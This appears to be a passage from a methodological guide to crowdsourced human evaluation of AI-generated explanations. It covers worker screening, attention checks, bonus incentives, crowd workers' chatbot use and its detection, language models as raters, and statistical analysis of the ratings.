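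Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a language model to explain each label it produced, such as "negative" for a film review. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the explanation supported the label. The researchers took 100 examples from each dataset and split them into batches of ten. To each batch they added an attention check, a question whose answer they already knew. If a worker failed the check or left a question blank, the researchers discarded the batch and collected new ratings for it. Five people rated each example, and an explanation counted as good if most of them judged that it supported the label.

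Wadhwa and colleagues put 20 trusted workers through four qualification rounds and kept eight, who each made about 1,600 judgements on average. In Schuff and colleagues' study of fifteen systems, 75 people each took part once and judged 25 answers.

| | Narang and colleagues | Wadhwa and colleagues | Schuff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | not stated | US, at least 98% approval, over 5,000 approved tasks | US, over 90% approval, Masters qualification |
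| Qualification test | not stated | four rounds | not stated |
| Checks on the work | one known answer per batch of ten | researchers read labels and reasons during qualification | two attention checks |

The *WT5?!* procedure works well when the researcher wants one verdict per explanation on a simple question that any careful reader can answer from the screen. It works less well for measuring helpfulness, because if an explanation helps two people out of five, a majority vote records that it didn't help. When explanations were made of extracts, workers also saw only one extract at a time, so they couldn't notice that an important one was missing.

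A small trained group is better for labels that take judgement. An independent expert read 630 of the reasons that Wadhwa and colleagues' eight workers gave and found 87% of them plausible, with individual workers ranging from 74% to 94%. But training didn't make the workers equally strict. When rating one model's answers to the same set of questions, one worker chose "complete" 69% of the time and another 43%. In a group this small, a single lenient worker affects about an eighth of the data.

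After 1,600 judgements, these workers also no longer resembled ordinary users much. The 75 workers in the fifteen-system study resemble them more closely. They are still not fully typical, because Amazon gave the Masters qualification to workers with a strong record on its platform. Soprano found that the quality of workers' truthfulness judgements depends partly on their experience.

### Platform and eligibility

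Mechanical Turk has closed, so nobody can repeat the fifteen-system study with the same entry requirements. In the platform's last years, those requirements also did little to guarantee that workers wrote their own answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in July and August 2025, and every participant had an approval rate above 98%. They estimated that over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to write at least one answer, compared with under 10% on Prolific.

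A worker's approval rate is the share of their past submissions that researchers accepted, and researchers accept nearly all submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers on Prolific approved 99.7% of the ordinary submissions in its sample and 99.6% of those where the worker had help from ChatGPT. When approval is this common, requiring a rate of 90% or even 98% will exclude few workers.

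An account may not belong to the person using it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. Some apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Requiring workers to live in the United States doesn't stop someone who has bought an American account. A short reading exercise tests workers' English more directly, and their English matters more for this task than where they live.

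### Training and qualification tests

In Wadhwa and colleagues' qualification task, workers judged five answers about each of three articles, and the researchers read every label and reason. This screening makes sense when the aim is to produce labels, because a worker who misses errors would label some answers wrongly.

A screening test that admits only people who catch wrong answers would spoil a study of over-reliance, because those participants would catch most of the system's wrong answers. For such a study, the test should check only that workers can read the language and have understood the instructions.

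Practice questions also teach workers how far to trust the system before the study begins, if the researcher tells them after each one whether the system was right. She can avoid this by using one practice screen that explains the three statements without saying whether the answer is right.

### Pay and bonuses

Wadhwa and colleagues paid workers $2 per article, which had four or five questions, and added 20% after every batch. That comes to about 50 cents per question, or around $15 an hour by their estimate. They released only 20 tasks every 12 to 24 hours so that tired workers wouldn't rush through hundreds.

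Bonuses for correct verdicts need more care, because they change which verdict is worth giving. Suppose a worker gains *g* for accepting a right answer, loses *l* for accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for rejecting. If she thinks the answer is right with probability *p*, accepting pays on average when

p > l / (g + l)

In the study of spoken explanations by González and colleagues, workers gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. If rejecting an answer neither earns nor loses money, a worker who wants to earn the most should accept any answer she thinks is more than 50% likely to be right. If the loss rises to 45 cents, she should accept only answers she thinks are more than 75% likely to be right. Without any penalty, she should accept everything. A researcher who wants to reward accuracy without favouring either verdict can pay the same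 amount for every correct decision, whether the worker accepts or rejects the answer.

Even a neutral bonus gives workers a reason to look up the answer, which is a problem in studies where they may read only the explanation. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on better-paid submissions, although those tasks may also have differed in other ways. Flat pay therefore seems safer in explanation-only studies. A bonus makes more sense when workers may search freely, because the researcher wants them to put extra effort into finding the truth.

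Helpfulness and understanding ratings have no correct answer, so workers can't be given a bonus for accuracy. Paying them for agreeing with the majority would teach them to guess how others will rate an answer instead of giving their own opinion.

### Checks that test reading

Schuff and colleagues used two attention checks to filter out workers who didn't read the question or the explanations. An item such as "select 2 here" can't filter them out, because a worker can pass it without looking at an explanation.

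Another check is to plant a wrong answer and exclude anyone who accepts it. This removes careless workers, but also careful ones who trusted the system. Suppose 60 workers accept 30% of wrong answers and 40 more trusting workers accept 80%, so overall over-reliance is 50%. Excluding everyone who accepts one typical wrong answer would leave about 42 workers from the first group and 8 from the second. Measured over-reliance among those who remain would be 38%, although nobody had changed their behaviour. Errors that are obviously planted could also make workers suspect that every later explanation is meant to trick them.

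To check whether workers read an explanation, a researcher can ask a neutral question about its content. For instance, after seeing the system's answer and explanation about Horilka, a worker could choose which of four ingredients the explanation mentioned as a rare alternative to grain: honey, plums, rice or milk. The right choice, honey, appears in neither the question nor the answer, and knowing it doesn't require an opinion about the system. To check whether people can guess it, the researcher can first try the question on a few who haven't seen the explanation.

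An attention-check question should come after the ratings so that it can't affect them. It may still make people read later explanations more closely. Putting most of the checks near the end limits this effect, but late checks can't show whether a worker was paying attention at the start.

Both the number of checks and their content matter. In the next table, we assume that a careful worker fails any one check 3% of the time, and that someone clicking at random between two options fails it 50% of the time.

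| Rule for excluding a worker | Careful workers excluded | Random clickers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the only check | 3% | 50% |
| Fails either of two checks | 5.9% | 75% |
| Fails both of two checks | 0.1% | 25% |
| Fails at least two of four checks | 0.5% | 69% |

With one two-option check per batch, half of the batches answered at random would pass. Four checks with one mistake allowed catch more workers who click at random and exclude fewer careful ones. Giving each check four options instead of two would catch even more.

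### Time limits and exclusions

A time limit can be a deadline for the worker or a rule for discarding responses afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues gave workers two hours to finish an article, far more than they needed. The 2020 study by Schuff and colleagues instead discarded responses that took under 15 seconds or over five minutes.

Fixed time limits are unfair when explanations differ in length. In the fifteen-system study, the system that displayed all ten paragraphs averaged 924 words. Someone who reads 200 words a minute needs more than four and a half minutes for that, so a five-minute limit would remove many of the people who read everything but hardly affect workers who saw two sentences. A minimum time based on the number of words makes more sense. A maximum may not be necessary, since a long pause could just mean that the worker was interrupted.

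Researchers should write down all these rules before they see any ratings. Otherwise they can try several and keep whichever gives the clearest result, perhaps without noticing. They should also report how many workers they excluded in each condition. If a confusing explanation makes careless workers fail more checks, the workers left in that condition will be more careful than those in other conditions, and the explanation will look better than it is.

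Researchers can exclude someone's data and still pay them. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using a language model. Paying them seems right when the evidence is uncertain.

### Workers who use chatbots

Crowd workers began using chatbots soon after chatbots became available. Around June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts, and a classifier trained for this task attributed 33–46% of the 46 summaries to a language model. The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*) gave 168 Prolific workers the same task and estimated that about a third had used a language model. These figures probably overstate the problem for a task that takes three clicks, because summarising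 is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that software could complete a whole survey without a person. According to his abstract, quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), his program got past instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose machines. He called the threat to survey research "potentially existential". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated the threat by conflating separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the debate.

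Programs acting alone may be a small share of survey respondents. *AI-Assisted Submissions* cites an estimate of no more than 1% on most platforms, though its lead author is the same Prolific employee. Some checks also still work against these programs. In a test by Çelebi and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. But a video check doesn't stop a real person from using a chatbot in another tab.

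Sehgal and colleagues measured how often crowd workers use ChatGPT on studies by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and that rate didn't rise over time. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11% admitted to ever using AI on a Prolific study.

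The 1% could be too low, because about three quarters of these people also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figure is also an average over all kinds of studies, many of which presumably gave workers no reason to ask a chatbot anything, whereas workers judging whether an answer is correct do have a reason.

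ChatGPT use was also concentrated, with 5% of the workers making 64% of the assisted submissions. In a study with five raters per system, one such worker would supply a fifth of a system's ratings.

Prolific's safeguards offer little protection for rating tasks. Its optional detector for language models screens only open-ended questions, but more than half of the AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers. In studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI, Sehgal and colleagues also found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision, and researchers had approved all of them.

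### Why a chatbot breaks the explanation-only condition

One system answered that the Kalahari covers 90,000 km² and made up a sentence to support it. Suppose a worker pastes the question into a chatbot, reads "about 900,000 km²" and rejects the system's answer. The analysis counts her verdict as correct, but she relied on the chatbot, so her verdict doesn't show whether people can catch this error from the explanation. Her helpfulness rating is also unreliable, because she judged the explanation after learning that it was false.

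If a worker checks an answer with a chatbot that runs on the same model as the system being tested, the chatbot may well give the same wrong answer, and she will believe she has verified it.

Chatbot use also reduces the measured benefit of an explanation, as free searching does. If chatbot users gain nothing from the explanation, a real benefit of 20 percentage points is measured as 19.8 points when 1% of workers use a chatbot, and as 4 points when 80% do. The error is harder to predict if poor explanations lead more workers to use a chatbot, because the groups then differ in chatbot use as well as in the explanation.

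### What paste logs and tab monitoring can show

A web page can record when a worker copies or pastes text and when she switches to another tab. Xu and Malkin logged these events, along with keystrokes and mouse movements, after disclosing this in the consent form. Their survey had open-ended questions, and pasting was a fairly good sign that a participant had used a language model. On a rating screen, which has no box to paste into, copying the question is the more useful signal.

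| Event | What it shows | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The worker copies the question | she may have put the text into another program | translation, notes |
| The worker leaves the tab for 30 seconds | she was looking at something else | a message, another paid task |
| The worker pastes a comment | she didn't type it into the form | she drafted it elsewhere or copied it from the explanation |
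| Nothing | she seems to have stayed on the page | she may have used a phone |

Tab switching is weak evidence that a worker searched for answers, because workers also switch tabs for other reasons. Suppose 5% of workers search for answers and 80% of those switch tabs, while 30% of the remaining workers also switch tabs. Only about 12% of the workers who switched tabs would be searchers, so excluding everyone who switched would remove about seven honest workers for every dishonest one.

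Pasting text also doesn't prove that a worker used a language model. In the 2023 Mechanical Turk study, workers pasted text in 41 of the 46 summaries, but at its stricter setting the classifier attributed only 15 of those 41 to a language model. Many workers had reused parts of the original abstract.

Researchers can also make copying harder, for example by disabling it or showing the text as an image. In a second experiment with 720 Prolific workers, Veselovsky and colleagues showed the text as an image and directly asked workers not to use language models. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. With the request alone, it fell only to 24.0%. But blocking copy and paste also removes evidence that workers copied or pasted text, and Xu and Malkin found that doing so made data from Mechanical Turk worse.

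Asking workers not to use AI is free and may be enough on a good platform. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, they detected no use. Their methods could have missed some, though, and AI use on Prolific was already low without the request.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used a language model is less dependable. In the 720-person experiment, only 11 of 31 workers whose summaries showed strong signs of a language model admitted using one. More workers may admit it if the researcher promises to pay them anyway.

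Since no log can prove what one worker did, it may be more useful to estimate how common searching is in the whole group. The researcher can include a few obscure questions with explanations that don't settle them, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. People who don't search should judge about 50% of these correctly. If people who search would get 95% right and the group gets 55%, about 11% of its verdicts came from searching:

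(0.55 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 0.11

This shows whether the explanation-only condition held well enough to interpret the results, though it won't identify any workers who broke it. The estimate needs many verdicts, because a five-point difference can easily arise by chance.

### Could a language model do the rating?

If some workers pass the questions to a chatbot anyway, a researcher might consider asking one herself to save money. Whether she should depends on which of the three statements she wants rated.

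A model with a search tool could help establish whether an answer is true, if people check its findings. But ratings of "The answer is correct" measure whether people believe the answer, which a model can't show. A researcher who had relied on models as raters in *Label Over Logic?* would have underestimated how much source labels sway people.

How people rate the statement "The explanation helps me to decide" depends on what they already know. A language model that can already give the size of the Kalahari doesn't need the explanation, so its rating can only be an estimate of what a person would say. Such estimates may match people's average rating without reflecting how much their ratings differ. Xu and Malkin cite research in which language models gave less varied and more positive survey answers than people did.

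The understanding statement is the hardest one for a language model to rate in place of crowd workers, because it is about a person's own experience. The model's ratings could also be misleading, since explanations helped language models far more than people in Hong and Roth's prediction test.

A researcher who wants to use model ratings should first compare them with people's ratings on screens where people rate one statement much higher than another. Matching the averages for good systems is weak evidence, because most of the real systems in the fifteen-system study scored around 6 for helpfulness, and a model that always answered 6 would look accurate. The system with random answers and gold sentences is a better test, because workers rated it much higher for helpfulness than for understanding. A model that gave it about the same score for both would not be a usable substitute for workers.

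Models can do more limited jobs without replacing crowd workers. Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scoring guide and each worker's label and written reasons, and had it convert the worker's opinion to a finer scale, a score out of 100. Its scores differed from the average of three experts' scores by about eight points.

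## Assigning questions and analysing the ratings

After recruiting raters, a researcher has to decide which systems and questions each will judge. This choice affects how much the results depend on the particular people hired, and the analysis has to account for it.

### One system per rater or several

Each worker in the fifteen-system study rated only one system. Workers averaged about 66 seconds per question, so 25 questions took just under half an hour. Rating 25 questions for each of the fifteen systems would have taken almost seven hours.

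The drawback is that different people rate each system. Some people give a 6 to anything they can follow, while others rarely go above 4. If two generous raters are in the same group of five, the system they rate looks better than it is. When the same people rate both systems, a generous rater raises both averages, so the difference between them changes little.

A rater who sees several systems may judge each one by comparison with the last. Two sentences on the Kalahari may seem clear to her after ten Wikipedia paragraphs about deserts, but long-winded after a single well-chosen sentence. She also learns as she goes, so if she has just believed a wrong answer from one system, she may check the next one more carefully. By the end she is tired, which could lower the ratings of whichever system comes last.

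The usual remedy is to vary the order so that each system comes first and last equally often. This balances out fatigue but not every contrast effect, because a terrible system may raise the next one's ratings more than a good system lowers them. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the analysis using only each person's ratings of the first system they saw, since no earlier system can have influenced those ratings.

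With two or three systems, it seems best to have every worker rate all of them, in one block per system. The blocks matter for ratings of a whole system, such as usability, because workers need to know which answers came from it. With fifteen systems, each worker can realistically rate only one or a few.

### With and without the explanation

To measure whether an explanation helps, the researcher needs verdicts with and without it. If the same person sees a question both ways, the first showing affects the second. A worker who has read in the explanation that the Kalahari covers 900,000 km² still knows this when the question appears without it. This makes the measured benefit smaller than the real one, as also happens when workers search the web.

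If people rate each answer first without its explanation and then with it, some will stick to their first verdict and others will improve just because they had a second look. The researcher can avoid both problems by splitting the questions into two sets with the same share of right answers and showing explanations for only one set.

| | Question set 1 | Question set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters | with explanations | without explanations |
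| The other half | without explanations | with explanations |

Every rater works in both conditions and every question appears in both, but no rater sees the same question twice. The same rotation works for comparing two systems. Without it, a rater who saw the right answer from one system could easily spot the other system's mistake.

People can still learn something general from the explanations, such as that the system often confuses a town with the desert around it, and apply it to the unexplained questions. If this seems likely, it's safer to give the explained and unexplained questions to separate groups of people.

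### How precise a system's average is

Each system in the fifteen-system study received 125 ratings of each statement from only five people. One person's ratings aren't independent. If a worker has given 24 explanations a 6 or 7, the 25th will probably get a high rating too, so that rating adds little information about how other people would rate the system.

The standard error shows how much an average would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with new people and questions. If R people rate a system and each judges her own random sample of Q questions, then

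standard error = √(rater variance / R + residual variance / (R × Q))

The rater variance measures how much raters differ in how generously they score overall. The residual variance covers everything else, including differences between questions. Both are squares of standard deviations. The next table uses invented standard deviations of 0.8 points between raters and 1.5 points for the residual.

| Raters per system | Questions per rater | Total ratings | Standard error |
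|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.19 |

Giving the five raters four times as many questions hardly reduces the standard error, because differences between the raters alone contribute 0.8/√5, or 0.36. Hiring four times as many raters instead produces the same number of ratings but halves the standard error. A researcher who treated the original 125 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.15, but those ratings give about as much precision as single ratings from 20 different people.

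With five raters per system, the difference between two systems has a standard error of 0.54, so a difference would have to be about 1.7 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Five raters are enough to detect the fall in understanding ratings from 6.1 to 2.1, but not to rank the real systems, because most of their helpfulness ratings lie within half a point of each other. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 47 raters per system, or around 700 people for fifteen systems. The earlier rough check on the constructed systems assumed that workers differed even more, which would raise these numbers.

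If the same five people rated 25 questions from each of two systems, instead of separate groups rating each system, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.54 to 0.19, as long as they all preferred one system by the same amount. If their preferences varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error would be 0.26, about half that for separate groups.

When all raters share the same questions, the formula needs an extra term inside the square root, the question variance divided by the number of shared questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises everyone's ratings, and adding more raters doesn't correct for that. If questions differ by a standard deviation of 0.6 points and everyone judges the same 25, the standard error can't fall below 0.12 points. When two systems answer the same questions, much of this error cancels out of the difference between their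 ratings, since an easy question tends to be easy for both.

Schuff and colleagues simulated question pools smaller than the 100 they used and found that the correlations between ratings and joint F1 stabilised with as few as 20 questions. This suggests that 100 questions were enough, but the simulation varied only the questions, not the raters, so it doesn't show that five raters were enough.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, showed how much the people matter in real data. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. From these ratings they simulated two models, one that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses changed at random, and tested whether accuracy could tell them apart. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 if they ignored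 the fact that each person had rated many conversations, and 0.045 if they took it into account. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one.)

In a second dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20, which is closer to an ordinary crowdsourcing task. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed to separate the models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Neither dataset is about explanations, so the exact numbers won't apply to explanation studies, but those studies also collect multiple ratings from each person.

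Readers often can't check this in published work. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments with human ratings from a 2019 language-processing conference. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34% of the experiments, and the total number of workers was missing for 28%.

### Models that account for raters and questions

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of an explanation while allowing for generous raters and easy questions. For verdicts, the researcher can use a logistic version. It predicts the log-odds that a rater accepts an answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting:

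log-odds of accepting = a + b × right + c × explained + d × right × explained + rater effect + question effect

Here, "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "explained" is 1 if the rater saw the explanation. The number c is the change in raters' willingness to accept wrong answers when they see the explanation, and c + d is the change for right answers. If d is above zero, the explanation helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

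In the earlier example, an explanation raised acceptance from 60% to 80% for right answers and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones. Without the rater and question effects, c is 0.81 and d is only 0.17, so the explanation mostly made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

If each rater judges answers both with and without explanations, the statistical model should also let the benefit of explanations vary from rater to rater. Otherwise, two or three raters who benefit a lot can make the average effect look more certain than it is.

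Agreement scales need a different model because their steps may be unequal. Suppose a worker rates two explanations from one system 6 and 6, and two from another 4 and 7. The first system has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if she saves the 7 for explanations she finds far better than a 6, her 7 might be equivalent to a 9 on a scale with equal steps. The second system would then average 6.5, and she would prefer it. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows mathematically that averaging ratings can reverse people's preferences in this way.

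*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains that an ordinal model treats each rating as a rough report of an opinion on a continuous scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into the available options, so the model doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal. A seven-point item has six cutpoints. If 10% of the ratings are 1 and 15% are 2, the first two cutpoints on a standard bell curve are at −1.28 and −0.67. An explanation that shifts opinions up by 0.5 would then reduce the 1s to about 4% and the 2s to about 8%. In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the shift together, along with the rater and question effects.

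Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found only ten analyses that used them. Of 527 other statistical tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed equal steps, including some that researchers choose in order to avoid such assumptions. Even so, unequal steps are unlikely to explain a fall from 6.1 to 2.1, though they matter more when two systems average 6.1 and 6.3.

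No model can make up for having too few people. The basic ordinal model assumes that everyone has the same cutpoints, apart from a general shift up or down, so it would misrepresent the ratings of a worker who uses only 1 and 7.

Whichever model she uses, the researcher needs a different comparison for each question.

| Question | Comparison | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Do people think the answer is correct? | acceptance of right and wrong answers, for each system | logistic |
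| Do people feel that the explanation helps them decide? | helpfulness ratings for different explanations of the same answers | ordinal |
| Does it help them decide? | verdicts with and without the explanation, for right and wrong answers | logistic |
| Do people feel that they understand the model? | understanding ratings for different explanations of the same answers | ordinal |
| Can they predict the model? | correct predictions by people who have and haven't seen explanations | logistic |

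### What low agreement means

Researchers often report how well raters agree. For seven-point ratings, the measure of agreement should treat 6 and 7 as closer than 1 and 7, as *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out. Weighted kappa does this, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. In the fifteen-system study, weighted kappa was 0.42 for correctness, 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.33 for understanding. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that these values are low. The values are also based on few shared questions. If the researchers drew the questions at random, two workers who rated the same system had only about six in common.

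Schuff and colleagues argue that low agreement among raters is a problem when ratings are used as labels for individual explanations, but need not be one when they are used to compare systems. A single noisy rating is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is good, which a developer might want to know in order to train another model. Their study was meant to capture people's subjective opinions, including the noise, and they say that suitable statistics can deal with noise when comparing whole systems.

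They are right about noise that varies randomly from one question to the next. With the invented numbers above, a single rating differs from the average opinion by about 1.7 points, and the average of a system's 125 ratings differs by 0.38. But nearly all of that 0.38 comes from differences between the five people, and adding questions won't reduce that part. Their argument therefore holds for a study with many raters per system but is much weaker for their own.

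It also assumes that people disagree about the explanation and not about what the rating question means. If half of the workers take "helps me to understand" to mean that the text is clear, and the other half that it leads to the answer, the average mixes ratings of two different things. Asking a few workers in a pilot study to explain their ratings would reveal this better than kappa.

Low agreement can be harmless. If everyone gives a good system 6s and 7s, kappa can be close to zero because the ratings vary so little. High agreement doesn't prove quality, since many people in the study of reasoning traces picked the same wrong sentence.

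### Choosing the comparisons in advance

A preregistration is a dated plan that a researcher files before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions the plan should answer, including how the researcher selects the outputs, how much statistical power the sample gives, what the raters see and how she will process their responses. For a rating study, the plan should also name the main comparison and the model. She can still explore the data afterwards but should present anything she finds that way as an idea for the next study.

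Without a plan, it is easy to find differences that aren't real. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, and comparing every pair on three ratings takes 315 tests. If the systems were all equally good, about 16 of these tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction, which Schuff and colleagues applied to their correlations, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 315 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.00016, which a study with five raters per system could rarely achieve. Planning only three comparisons raises the threshold to a more manageable 0.017 or so.

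Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but protects equally well against false positives. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, all three results pass, whereas Bonferroni's method would accept only the first.

### Reporting the three results side by side

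Averaging the ratings into a single score hides the differences that the three statements are meant to reveal. The system with random answers and gold sentences scored 5.4 for helpfulness and 2.1 for understanding. A system that people found mediocre on both could have the same average, 3.75. It's better to report each result separately, with its uncertainty.

The unweighted method described earlier, known as Pareto ranking, can rank the systems. The researcher finds the top group, made up of systems that no other system beats outright, then removes it and repeats the procedure to find the second group, and so on. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume equal steps on the rating scale.

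Schuff and colleagues ranked their fifteen systems on usability, effort, helpfulness, correctness, understanding and time, which placed eight systems in the top group, six in the second and one in the third. The second group included both SAE, a real system with a helpfulness rating of 6.3, and the system that returned random answers with random sentences. The researchers warn that the groups become less informative when there are many measures and few systems. A developer can also get a system into the top group by improving just one score.

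The ranking also doesn't account for uncertainty. IRC, 63rd on the official leaderboard, reached the top group, and the researchers credit it with a combination of strengths. But in the published averages, HGN beats IRC on usability, understanding, correctness, effort and time, and the two tie at 6.3 for helpfulness. IRC can be in the top group only because its unrounded helpfulness rating was higher than HGN's by less than a tenth of a point, a difference that five new raters could easily reverse.

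Besides setting a minimum standard for correctness, a researcher could repeat the ranking many times, each time with a new random sample of her raters, and report how often each system reaches the top group. With only five raters per system, these frequencies would still be rough estimates.

### Repeating a study

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations from public information alone. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) says results are hard to reproduce partly because past reporting was poor and partly because text quality is hard to measure. These problems now affect more than the original studies because, as *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) notes, researchers increasingly use human ratings to test whether language models can judge text.

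*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for recording how a study was done. For a rating study, the most useful addition is the individual ratings, with anonymous codes for the raters, codes for the questions, and the order in which each rater saw the questions. Without the codes, other researchers can't tell whether a system got high ratings because it was good or because its raters were generous. Pandita and colleagues found few public datasets that include these codes.

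Schuff and colleagues state that they release their ratings and analysis code, but not the questions and answers, because these belong to HotpotQA's secret test set. Other researchers could therefore reanalyse the ratings but not show new workers the same screens.

If a study were repeated exactly but with five new raters, a system's average would typically change by about half a point, and sometimes by a full point, given the invented standard deviations above. A drop in helpfulness from 6.1 to 5.6 therefore doesn't suggest that either study went wrong.
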